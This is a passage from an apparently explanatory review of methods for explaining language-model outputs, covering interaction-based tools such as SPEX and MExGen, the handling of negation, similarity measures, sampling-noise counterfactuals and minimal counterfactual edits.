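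1. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique that engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals.
2. It runs the model on the masked texts and combines the outputs so that every possible interaction falls into one of a few hundred bins. If few interactions are large, many bins contain only one large interaction.
3. It changes the masks in a planned way. Each interaction responds with its own pattern of plus and minus signs, and the code translates the pattern into a list of words.
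4. It subtracts the interactions it has found, which can expose others in the same bins, and repeats the search.

The result is a formula that predicts the model's output for any masking of the text. In the main experiments, a 200-word review took 31,488 runs of the model, which is far fewer than the 2²⁰⁰ possible maskings but still a lot for one explanation.

The researchers tested the formulas on random maskings and measured how much of the variation in the model's output the formulas predicted, where 1 is perfect. They compared the formulas with LIME, which scores words or sentences separately.

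| Material | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews of 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews of 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about passages of 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Questions about articles, 64–127 sentences in total | 0.63 | 0.53 |

These results are good evidence that interactions matter. But a random masking hides about half the text, so the scores mostly reflect how the model handles texts full of gaps. A formula could score well on such texts and still be wrong about the complete review.

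The assumption that few interactions matter has some support. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that interactions in language models are highly sparse. But the SPEX formula for a review of 128–255 words contained about 114 terms on average, far more than most people would want to read.

Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX's interactions with the sentences that people marked as necessary for answering a question. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that such annotations are flat lists, so a match with them can't show that the model combined the items in the way an interaction implies. It also notes that the researchers tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

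### A puzzle with a "not" that nobody masked

Apart from "never fails", the most relevant example in the SPEX paper is a trick version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading away from five people, and the model has to say whether "You should not pull the lever" is true. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that both uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards this answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the classic version too well, in which the trolley is heading towards the people.

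Another possible explanation is that the model overlooked "not", read the statement as "You should pull the lever", and correctly called that false. SPEX masked words only in the description of the puzzle and always left the statement intact, so it couldn't have detected this mistake. The interaction it found may be real, but the test needed to include a version of the statement without "not".

### Fewer runs, with a stronger assumption

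Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that when a large group of words has a strong interaction, smaller groups within it usually do too. When they removed one word at a time from each of the strongest interactions, the remaining group was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time, for both film reviews and image captions.

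ProxySPEX runs the language model on random maskings and trains boosted decision trees, which take much less compute, to predict the outputs. It then extracts the interactions from the trees. With about 200 terms, the result was as accurate as with many more. Its predictions were 15–25% better than those of a method that scored words separately.

Negation doesn't always fit the assumption. Both tools measure each effect as an average over all the ways of masking the other words. In "not bad, just dreadful", the average effect of "bad" is zero, as is its Shapley value, so only one word in the pair "not, bad" has a strong effect. In "He is never not late", the words "never", "not" and "late" each have an average effect of zero, although the three together have a strong effect.

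Decision trees split on one word at a time, so they have trouble finding a group whose words have no effect separately. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a simulation with only five-way interactions. In a three-word example, an investigator could simply test all eight ways of masking the words. In a long review, however, the trees could miss a double negative even though their predictions remain good on average.

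ProxySPEX also discards weak effects to keep the formula short. It keeps the smallest group of terms that accounts for at least 95% of the total squared effect, according to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026). The dropped terms could easily include a negation in a minor remark.

Interaction formulas can also help with necessity tests. Butler and colleagues used theirs to choose a fixed number of words whose removal should change the output most, then removed them and ran the model again. Removing these words changed the output over 20% more than removing words chosen by scoring each word separately. A list of interactions can suggest which sets of words to test, but it is not itself a minimal explanation.

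### Scoring sentences and phrases

A simpler approach is to split the text into phrases instead of single words. If "not bad" and "just dreadful" are the units, the first scores +1 and the second −2. Only "just dreadful" is sufficient for the label "negative", and masking it changes the label to "positive". The original definition of a minimal explanation then gives the right answer.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes MExGen, a tool that uses such units for long texts and moves from coarse units to fine ones.

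1. It splits the text into sentences, or into larger units such as paragraphs.
2. It drops units, runs the model on what remains and turns each change in the output into a number.
3. It gives every unit a score. The simplest way is to drop one unit at a time and record how much the output changes.
4. It splits the highest-scoring units into phrases or words, leaves the rest whole and repeats the scoring.

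To test the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring parts first, until 20% of the text was gone, and measured how the model's output changed along the way. A higher figure means the tool found more influential parts. The comparison tool, PartitionSHAP, divides the text automatically and gives each span a Shapley value. The table shows four of the eight combinations of model and task.

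| Model and task | MExGen (a version based on LIME) | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, one-sentence news summaries | 13.6 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, longer news summaries | 26.4 | 22.1 |
| Flan-UL2, longer news summaries | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, answers to questions | 56.4 | 38.5 |

MExGen did better in seven of the eight combinations. Dropping one unit at a time worked almost as well as the more elaborate scoring methods. MExGen also beat DeepSeek-V3's own ranking of which parts mattered, by 12.7 to 10.5 on the one-sentence summaries but only by 14.1 to 13.5 on the longer ones.

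This tests necessity, since it removes the important parts from an otherwise complete text. It doesn't show whether those parts would be enough on their own. The experiments also didn't cover negation. If "not bad" decides the answer, it gets a high score, and the last step of MExGen may then split it into "not" and "bad", which could bring the original problem back.

The first version of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that users may ignore stop words, common words that carry little meaning by themselves. Standard lists of stop words often include "not", so anyone who follows this advice should first check their list for it.

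### Letting people choose the units

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users mark their own segments. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues argue that fixed units such as sentences may not suit the question a user wants to answer. Their example is a model that correctly decides not to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who doesn't want raw meat.

Scoring whole sentences identified the two relevant ones. The user then separated phrases such as "only dish" from the rest, and the fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. This score depends on what percentage of the words CafGa has to remove or restore, starting with the top-ranked segments, before the model's answer changes. With shorter segments, the answer can change after fewer words, so part of the rise may come from how the score is calculated. CafGa also scores each segment separately, even though the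 decision depends on the dish and the customer's preference together.

In a small study, ten people used CafGa to make explanations, and four experts compared these with explanations from two automatic tools, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. The experts found the human-made explanation most helpful in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. Four experts are too few for a firm conclusion, and they judged how informative the explanations were rather than how faithful. A person who chooses segments that look sensible may make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

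### Leaving "not" in place

ConceptX scores only words with substantial meaning and leaves words such as "the" and "is" in place. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, designed it partly to avoid the broken sentences that result from deleting words at random. ConceptX can remove a word or replace it with either a neutral word or its opposite.

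If "not" is one of the words that stay, the toy review is easy to explain. "Bad" always follows a visible "not", so it always adds 1 to the total, while "dreadful" always subtracts 2. "Dreadful" is then the only minimal sufficient set. But the method can never report "not". For the review "not bad", it would give "bad" as the whole reason for a positive label, and a reader would have to look back at the text to understand why.

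Amara and colleagues tested ConceptX with three language models by keeping only the highest-scoring words of a prompt and comparing the new response with the original. ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP, which scores every token. Editing the words that ConceptX ranked highest shifted the sentiment of the output by 0.252, compared with 0.131 for random edits. The scores therefore identify words that influence the output, but these tests don't show whether a reader would understand a word's role when "not" is missing from the explanation.

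### The grouping decides part of the answer

The same review has different minimal explanations when an investigator divides it differently, even though the model stays the same.

| Units | Minimal sufficient sets for "negative" |
|---|---|
| not / bad / just / dreadful | "bad", and also "dreadful" |
| not bad / just dreadful | "just dreadful" |
| not / bad, just dreadful | "bad, just dreadful" |
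| not bad, just dreadful | the whole review |

The second division works because whoever made it already knew which word "not" negates. A grammar program can often supply this knowledge, but it describes the grammar of the sentence, which the model may not follow. If a model treated "not" as a sign of complaint wherever it appeared, testing "not bad" as a unit would hide the mistake, so an investigator also has to test the words separately.

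Some sentences can't be divided well into segments. In "The room was not clean or quiet", "not" applies to both "clean" and "quiet". Segments in CafGa can't overlap, so "not" can't be in one segment with "clean" and another with "quiet". The user can put all four words in one segment, but the explanation then can't show whether the dirt or the noise mattered more.

Distance causes a similar problem. In "Nobody I spoke to at the hotel last weekend would call the food good", a unit made of neighbouring words has to include most of the sentence to contain both "nobody" and "good". Boyle and colleagues mention an earlier method that could group non-adjacent words but struggled with long texts. One version of MExGen masks only units close to the one it is scoring, so it never masks a sentence together with a distant remark that reverses it. SPEX's interactions, however, can join words from anywhere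 in the text.

Some premises apply to a whole document. Suppose a report begins, "Every statement below is false", and 40 statements follow. If the model applies the premise and adds up the statements, the first sentence reverses the effect of each of the others. SPEX could represent this with 40 separate interactions, which is still a tiny fraction of the possible ones. But a person could say in one sentence that the model reversed everything after the first line. Removing the premise would show that it matters, and a list of interactions would show which statements it affects, but someone would still have to notice that all 40 follow the same rule.

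## What changes when the model writes an answer instead of choosing a label?

Two labels are either the same or different, so an investigator who masks part of a review can immediately see whether the label has changed. Written answers are harder to compare. Suppose someone asks a model, "Are these tablets safe to take with milk?" and it replies, "Yes, they are safe to take with milk." With part of the question masked, it replies, "Milk is fine." This is the same advice in almost entirely different words. A reply of "No, they are not safe to take with milk" would reverse the advice while keeping most of the original words.

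The investigator therefore has to decide what counts as the same answer, and a set of words may be sufficient under one definition but not under another.

### Four ways to compare two answers

| Test | When the answers match | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every word is the same. | It rejects answers that say the same thing differently. |
| Probability of the original answer | The model still gives the original wording a high probability. | New wording can lower the probability as much as new advice. |
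| Similarity score | A program rates the two meanings as close. | The program may rate a sentence as close to its own negation. |
| Second classifier | A program puts both answers in the same category. | The result depends on the program and its categories. |

Requiring identical text is usually too strict. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which make the same recommendation. But the requirement can also be too lenient. If an investigator changes "Is it dangerous to take these with milk?" to "Is it safe to take these with milk?" and the model still answers "No", the text is identical, but the answer has changed from reassurance to a warning.

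The investigator finds the probability of the original answer by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token in turn. This can reveal changes that comparing answers would miss, such as a "yes" whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.85 (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026, *Compared to What?*). But if masking makes the model likely to begin with "Milk" instead of "Yes", the original sentence becomes improbable even though the new answer gives the same advice. Yang and colleagues warn that these probabilities are not meaningful for open-ended text and are unavailable for some commercial models.

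### Similarity scores can miss a reversal

Tools such as MExGen score parts of a prompt by how much the output changes, so they need a numerical measure of that change. One way to get it is to use an embedding model, which represents each whole output as a list of numbers, and then compare the two lists by cosine similarity. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested nine embedding models on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of them scored it as closer to its own negation than to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated as almost identical in meaning. The ninth scored the two as equally close. The table shows four of the models.

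| Embedding model | Similarity to the paraphrase | Similarity to the negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-large | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| bge-large | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| e5-large | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The models did better on a larger collection. When people rated two sentences as very similar, the models scored the first as closer to the second than to its own negation in 77% of cases. When people rated the pair as only roughly similar, the models scored the negation as closer in 52% of cases. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports that a reference answer for a language model also scored as highly similar to its own negation.

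Similarity scores can miss reversals of meaning, probably because reversing a sentence usually takes a word or two, while rewording it replaces most of the words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a program that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction has kept its meaning. One instruction began "Withhold the study drug" and its altered version began "Administer the study drug", yet the pair scored 0.96, far above the program's threshold of 0.60. The program approved every rewrite in the test, including 56 that changed the meaning and 15 that kept it. A different threshold would hardly have helped, since none achieved a balanced accuracy above 0.58, where guessing gives 0.50. The scores were less useful for detecting a change from "must" to "should" or a change in a quantity than for detecting negation.

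Embeddings contain some information about reversals. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original, the two best of nine configurations scored the paraphrase higher about 79–90% of the time, although the test had only ten pairs of each kind. An investigator can't rely on this, because a model that writes freely won't keep the number of shared words constant. Cao improved the scores by giving more weight to the numbers in the embedding that respond to negation. Anyone who uses a similarity score should at least check it on pairs such as "safe to take" and "not safe to take".

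### Turning the answer back into a label

A second classifier can sort answers into categories such as "safe", "unsafe" and "unclear". The definition of a minimal explanation then applies to the category as it would to any label. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) use categories that depend on the prompt as well as the answer, which solves the problem that "No" means different things in reply to different questions. They warn that broad categories lose important details and that too many narrow ones make the result hard to interpret.

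The second classifier can also misread a negation. Frias replaced the similarity score with a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, that model scored 0.83 on one collection of instructions but 0.53 on another, written separately. If such a classifier puts "not safe" in the category "safe", the minimal explanation will partly describe the classifier's mistake. This test still seems the best of the four when the question has a few clear answers, as long as someone checks the categories assigned to a sample of the model's responses.

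### One prompt, many answers

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the full question about the tablets 60% of the time. Then even the complete set of words fails to produce "yes" 40% of the time, so sufficiency has to be defined in terms of probability.

Let x be the full prompt, x_S the prompt with only the words in S visible, and Y the answer. An investigator could require either of two things:

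- a particular kind of answer, C, stays likely: P(Y in C | x_S) ≥ β;
- the whole range of answers stays about the same: d(P(Y | x_S), P(Y | x)) ≤ ε, where d measures the distance between two distributions.

If the masked question always gets "yes", S is sufficient for "yes" at any β. But S doesn't preserve the range of answers, because the full question gets "no" 40% of the time and S leaves out the words that lead the model to that answer.

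A classifier needs only one run to check whether a set is sufficient. Written answers can vary between runs, and even 40 runs would estimate a true rate of 60% only to within about 15 percentage points. A search has to repeat those runs for every set it tries. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but Beckers points out that a model with different settings is effectively a different model, so the explanation may not apply to the model people use.

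If the hidden words vary too, a single probability can be ambiguous. A 90% chance of "yes" could mean that nine in ten of the alternative prompts always get "yes", or that every prompt gets "yes" nine times in ten. An investigator would have to report the two kinds of variation separately to distinguish these cases.

### Distribution-based sensitivity analysis

Rauba and colleagues propose distribution-based sensitivity analysis (DBSA), which measures how much the range of answers changes when one word of the prompt changes. It needs only the model's outputs and an embedding model.

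1. Run the original prompt many times. The published code uses 40 runs by default.
2. Replace one word with a near neighbour, such as a synonym, and run the new prompt many times.
3. Turn every answer into an embedding.
4. Calculate the energy distance between the two groups of answers, E = 2A − B − C. A is the average distance between an original answer and a new one, B is the average distance among the original answers, and C is the average among the new ones.
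5. Shuffle the answers between the groups, 500 times by default, and count how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones. This share is the p-value.
6. Repeat with other neighbours of the word and average the results.

Subtracting B and C removes the variation between answers to the same prompt. Suppose those answers differ by 0.10 on average because of their wording, and reversing the advice adds 0.04. The energy distance is then 2 × 0.14 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.08. With enough runs, the shuffling test could detect this difference. But if another swap makes every answer more formal and adds 0.12, its energy distance is 0.24. DBSA then ranks the change of tone above the change from "safe" to "not safe".

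When Rauba and colleagues applied DBSA to a contract, "Agreement", "California" and "AI software" had large effects on the answers, while "product" and "governed" had little effect. In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. They interpret this as a sign of stability, but it could also mean that there were too few runs to detect an effect. These examples have no known right answers, so they can't show how accurate the scores are.

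The rankings of words also differed greatly between models. The correlation between two models' rankings ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, where 1 means identical rankings, and was only 0.14 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Rauba and colleagues attribute this disagreement to differences between the models. Repeating the analysis on the same model would show how much of it was due to chance.

DBSA in this form is poorly suited to negation. It may replace "not" with a near neighbour such as "never", which leaves the prompt negated, so "not" can get a low score even if deleting it would reverse every answer. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a related method that accepts any change to the prompt, including a deletion, and controls the error rate when an investigator tests many changes.

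A method of this kind could test sufficiency by comparing the model's answers to the full prompt with its answers to a masked one. But a high p-value would not prove the answers were the same, because with very few runs almost any set of words would pass. The investigator would have to choose the largest acceptable difference and show that the real difference is probably smaller.

We need to allow for harmless changes in wording as well as randomness, because both can change a model's answer. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased one sentence. In another experiment, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the model's random variation, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with the effects of paraphrasing.

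This is a serious problem for DBSA, because swapping in a synonym is close to paraphrasing. A high score may show where the model is sensitive to wording rather than which word's meaning decided the answer. The same comparison would improve a necessity test. If deleting "not" changes the answers, the investigator should check that a paraphrase altering as many tokens changes them less. Yang and colleagues note that some paraphrases change the meaning slightly, which makes real effects harder to establish.

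### Words in the answer can cause later words

Each generated token depends on the earlier ones, so the causal model of a written answer is a chain, whereas the model used for images has two layers. Beckers represents the chain with the prompt X, the tokens T₁, …, Tₖ and the complete text Y.

The chain matters if an explanation can include words the model wrote. Suppose a user writes, "I take aspirin. Are these tablets safe for me?" and the model replies, "You take aspirin, so no." Suppose also that the model copies "aspirin" from the prompt, and that it says "no" whenever the word appears in the prompt or earlier in the reply.

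Forcing the reply to contain "aspirin" guarantees the "no", so the generated word is sufficient. But changing only that word leaves the "no" in place, because "aspirin" is still in the prompt. Changing the word in the prompt alters both the generated word and the "no". The generated "aspirin" is therefore sufficient without being part of an actual cause, and Chockler and Halpern's theorem, which lets ReX skip the check for causes, no longer applies.

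An investigator who changes a generated word must decide whether to let the model rewrite the words after it. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, tried both approaches on fictional, model-written census records. They changed a person's sex and let the model write a new income, either keeping the details in between, such as occupation, or letting the model rewrite those as well. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when the researchers changed their sex to female, and the changes in income varied more when the model could also rewrite the other details.

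The two-layer model still works if the explanation contains only words from the prompt and treats the whole answer as one output. The generated tokens are then part of the output's equation, as a network's internal activations are. But the theorem also requires the inputs to include everything that directly affects the output, and random sampling affects it. Researchers can either add the random numbers used in sampling to the model as inputs or replace the equations with probabilities.

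### Beckers's account

Beckers chooses probabilities. In his nondeterministic causal models, a token's parents, meaning the variables that directly affect it, determine only how likely each token is. He uses these models to work out what a language model might have written if the prompt had been different. His answer, which he calls the simple semantics, is to run the model on the other prompt:

P*(Y* = y* | Y = y, X = x, X* = x*) = P(Y = y* | X = x*).

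The asterisks mark the imagined case. The original answer y appears only on the left, so it makes no difference to the result.

Beckers derives this from the chain of tokens. He assumes that we learn from a run only what each step produced from the inputs it actually had. Every generated token depends on the whole prompt, so changing any part of the prompt gives every step new inputs, and nothing we learned from the original run applies.

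Chatzi and colleagues instead keep the random numbers from the original run. Their method uses a sampler called Gumbel-Max.

1. For each possible next token, take the logarithm of its probability.
2. Add a random number from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution.
3. Choose the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.
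4. Change the prompt or an earlier token, then generate the rest again with the same random numbers.

Reusing the same random numbers during sampling favours the original tokens. If the sampler chooses token A when A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, it will choose A again when A's probability rises to 0.7. This property is called counterfactual stability. In one test, researchers changed the name of a story's heroine from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve. With the same random numbers, the next part of the story stayed the same, though the ending changed from sad to happy. With new random numbers, the story diverged after a few words.

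In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method that infers suitable random numbers from a finished text, so nobody has to store them.

### One question under both readings

Suppose the model answers the tablet question with one word, and the chance of "yes" is 60% for the full question and 40% when "with milk" is masked. In one run, the model answered "yes" to the full question. How likely is "yes" to have been the answer in that same run if "with milk" had been masked?

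On Beckers's reading, the chance is 40%, whatever happened in the actual run.

With fixed noise, the answer depends on the random numbers. Suppose they were 1.2 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no".

| Question | Total for "yes" | Total for "no" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | log 0.6 + 1.2 = 0.69 | log 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.82 | yes |
| Masked | log 0.4 + 1.2 = 0.28 | log 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.41 | yes |

The model outputs "yes" again, although "no" is now more likely, because the random numbers happened to produce "yes". Of all the random numbers that would have produced the original "yes", two thirds produce it again. If sufficiency requires at least a 50% chance of "yes", the visible words are sufficient when the noise is fixed but not on Beckers's reading.

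The figure of two thirds comes from the sampler, not from the model's probabilities. A sampler could draw a number between 0 and 1 and output "yes" to the full question if the number is below 0.6. To give the masked question a 40% chance of "yes", it could output "yes" for numbers below 0.4, which again preserves two thirds of the original "yes" answers. It could also output "yes" only for numbers above 0.6, which would change every original "yes" to "no". Counting the answers to each question wouldn't distinguish these samplers.

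The core of Beckers's objection is that fixing Gumbel noise replaces the model's sampler with a convenient one and treats the result as the same model. A literal account would instead include the model's actual random number generator, which may depend on something like the time of day, so what the model would have said could depend on the day of the week. An idealised account would treat the sampling as truly random. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible, and defend Gumbel noise as simple and well established in research on decisions.

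Beckers also objects that when an explanation looks for a small edit to the prompt that changes the output, a preference for similar answers makes that edit harder to find. Pona and colleagues add that fixed noise favours the same token even when its meaning has changed. If an investigator replaces "safe" with "dangerous" in the tablet question, the method still favours "yes", which now gives the opposite advice.

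### The case for fixing the noise

The best argument for fixed noise comes from input changes that don't affect the output probabilities. Beckers gives the example of 1,000 equally likely outputs that remain equally likely after the input changes. On his reading, the chance of getting the same output again is only one in 1,000, whereas with fixed noise the same output is certain. If a stray comma left every probability the same, someone who asked whether it changed a particular answer would expect to hear that it didn't.

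Beckers can reply that the two distributions are identical, so comparing them also shows that the comma had no effect. He also offers a way to impose stability without fixing any noise, by ruling out answers that have become relatively less likely than the original one. But this has a drawback that his paper doesn't discuss. Pona and colleagues hold that imagined answers, averaged over all the actual runs, should match the model's real probabilities. In the tablet example, Beckers's rule gives a 40% chance of "yes" after an actual "yes" and no chance after an actual "no". The average is 0.6 × 40% = 24%, when it should be 40%. Fixing the noise gives chances of two thirds and zero, which average to the correct 40%. The simple semantics also gives an average of 40%.

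Fixed noise can also reduce the number of samples needed to compare models. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used the same random numbers for different models on the same questions. This cut the number of samples by up to 75% without changing each model's range of answers, but the benefit disappeared when the models were very different. They also note that the default sampler in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, already uses Gumbel-Max, which weakens the objection that the method replaces the sampler.

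The saving should carry over to comparing a full prompt with a masked one. In the tablet example, separate runs of the two questions give different answers 52% of the time, in both directions. With shared noise, the answers differ only 20% of the time, always from "yes" to "no", so estimating the gap between the prompts to the same precision takes about a third as many runs. The benefit is less certain for long answers, because each random number is tied to a position in the answer. If the answer to the masked prompt has an extra "not" near the beginning, every later word shifts position and gets different noise.

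The two approaches therefore conflict less when sufficiency concerns the whole range of answers, since both leave each prompt's probabilities unchanged and shared noise only makes those probabilities easier to compare. They conflict over whether one particular answer would have been different. Beckers's view seems right in that case, unless the investigator knows which sampler produced the answer. His method also works with any model that accepts prompts, while fixing the noise requires control of the sampler or access to the token probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

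## Is the smallest edit a better explanation than the smallest subset?

An edit can show what a text lacks, which a subset of its words can't do directly. To rule out every negation of "good" in "The food was really good", a set of words had to include "the", "was" and "really", but an edit can insert "not" and show that the label changes.

A counterfactual edit is a small change to the input that changes the output. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define the edited text as

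x′ = arg min d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

x′ is the text closest to the original x among those that the model f labels differently. The distance d could be the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn x into x′.

If masking is the only edit allowed, the smallest edit is the smallest necessary set, so finding it answers a different question from finding a sufficient set.

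Like a necessity test, an edit picks out "dreadful" in the toy review "not bad, just dreadful". Replacing it with a neutral word such as "long" leaves normal English, so the model is less likely to react to strange input than when most of the words are missing.

An edit also makes clear which alternative it explains. If a classifier can answer "positive", "neutral" or "negative", someone might ask why it labels "The soup was good" positive rather than neutral, or positive rather than negative. Changing "good" to "hot" answers the first question, and changing it to "bad" answers the second. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) extends Halpern and Pearl's definition to such questions.

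### The trouble with "not"

The main objection to using the smallest edit as an explanation is that inserting "not" reverses almost any sentence. The same edit produces "The food was not really good", "The plot is not original" and "The tablets are not safe". Any English speaker already knows that it works, so it reveals nothing specific about the text or the model.

Common distance measures even favour this edit. Kalyvas and colleagues calculate closeness as 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. If we count in words, inserting "not" into "The food was really good" gives 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, and replacing "good" with "bad" gives 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Embedding similarity has the same problem, because embedding models often produce very similar embeddings for a sentence and its negation.

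Tools that edit text have used negation less often than the objection might suggest. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) used simple rules to sort edits by type. Negations made up about 15% of GPT-3's edits to sentence pairs and about 8% of the edits to film reviews by an earlier tool, Polyjuice. But neither tool searched for the smallest possible edit, and one that did might choose "not" more often.

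The edit also fails more often than one would expect. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to edit texts so that a BERT classifier would change its label. The models often only added "not", and the label frequently stayed the same. Wang and colleagues call this a shallow shortcut but don't report how often it failed.

One reason inserting "not" can fail to change a label is that the task doesn't depend on negation. "The minister did not resign" is still about politics, so its topic label shouldn't change. Another possible reason is that the classifier ignores "not", in which case the failed edit reveals a fault. Inserting "not" is therefore uninformative mainly when it changes the label as expected.

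### Making the edit more informative

A simple remedy is to forbid inserting negations but allow removing them. Changing "not bad" to "bad" removes a word that is in the text, so it is a specific explanation. However, a list of forbidden words would have to include "hardly", "nobody" and phrases such as "I wish I could say that". The rule would also make it impossible to show that a label depends on the absence of a negation.

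We could instead look at where "not" has to go to change the label. Suppose a classifier labels "The plot was dull, but the acting was wonderful" as positive. Inserting "not" before "wonderful" changes the label, but inserting it before "dull" doesn't. The position of "not" therefore shows that the label depends on the praise for the acting. This works best for long texts, since a sentence with a single claim has only one useful place for "not".

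Several different edits can reveal more than one. For the statement "My taxes are $135", GPT-3 alone produced "My taxes are not $135". Dixit and colleagues gave it words from related texts with a different label, and it then produced "My taxes are probably over $135", which shows that the amount matters. But variety made the edits larger and less reliable. The average edit distance for film reviews was 0.51, compared with 0.16 for edits by people. In samples that the researchers checked by hand, about 40% of the edited texts did not deserve the intended label. (They wanted the edits as training data, so they cared about the correct label and not only the model's prediction.)

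An edit also has to stay close to the original, because an unrelated sentence can have the desired label without explaining why the original had a different one. *iFlip* (2026) uses feedback to improve edits over several rounds. In one example, the goal was to edit "A man making designs in the dirt outside" so that it contradicted a description of a man drawing in the dirt. The second round succeeded with "A man is carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors", which keeps almost nothing except the man. Later rounds restored the original scene but lost the new label.

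Edits that don't change the output are useful too, because they rule out other explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of a model's behaviour by editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. For example, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range. The paper counts a claimed effect as real if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by no more than 15. An investigator had found each of the false claims promising enough to test, so a reader would probably have found them plausible. For a review, this approach would report that replacing "wonderful" changed the label and that replacing "dull" did not.

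### What the listener already believes

Whether an edit is trivial depends on who receives it. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, start from counterfactual explanations but argue that what makes an explanation good must also depend on how strongly the listener already believes each fact it could offer. For example, the edit "not really good" is useless to a developer who knows that a classifier handles negation, but it answers her question if she suspects that the classifier ignores "not".

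Halpern's definition already allows for some of this through the context set K, as with the trivial explanation of the fire in the wet forest. In the more general version, K can contain different causal models as well as different contexts, so it can represent a developer who doesn't know whether the classifier takes "not" into account.

In practice, a program rarely has information about what its user believes. It might ask, or it might treat ordinary grammar as common knowledge and leave out edits that depend only on it. But if the user wrongly assumes that the classifier handles "not", leaving out the edits that test this won't correct the mistake. The program would first have to check the belief against the model by running the trivial edit, even if it doesn't report the result.

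Mahon and colleagues also argue that their definition helps explain why language model outputs are hard to explain well. It is fairly easy to guess how a reader believes a review affects its label, but much harder to guess what they believe about the many influences on a long written answer.

### Who makes the edits?

Early tools used separate models to find the edits. According to *CREST* (2023), researchers wanted edited texts to have a different label, stay close to the original, read fluently and differ from one another. The tool MiCE masked the words that most affected a classifier, had a language model fill the gaps, and searched for the fewest masks that would change the label. Polyjuice used a version of GPT-2 trained to make particular types of change, such as negation.

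A language model can now edit the input to change its own answer. Kalyvas and colleagues tested this with ten models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. Each model labelled a text, edited it to change the label, and then labelled the edited text in a new run. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also more often edited the words that people had marked as evidence.

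In one version of the test, the model first had to say which parts of the text were the reasons for its label, then edit those parts. The edits became smaller and more plausible, matching the human evidence better, but they changed the label less often, so they were no more faithful.

These measures can't detect the trivial edit of inserting "not" before "good", which probably changes the label and then counts as faithful. If people marked "really good" as evidence, an insertion inside that phrase also counts as a match with human reasoning. Larger models might therefore score better partly because they handle negation better. Counting the negations among the successful edits would help check this.

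Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They found that models can't reliably provide good counterfactual explanations of their own decisions, and warned that misleading ones give users a false picture of the model. The two studies are compatible, because an edit can change the label without being a good explanation. In both cases, it is safest to run the edited text through the model before trusting the edit.

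### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) apply the idea to prompts and written answers in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. They look for the part of a prompt that leads a model to write something with a particular property, such as toxic language, and they identify four challenges.

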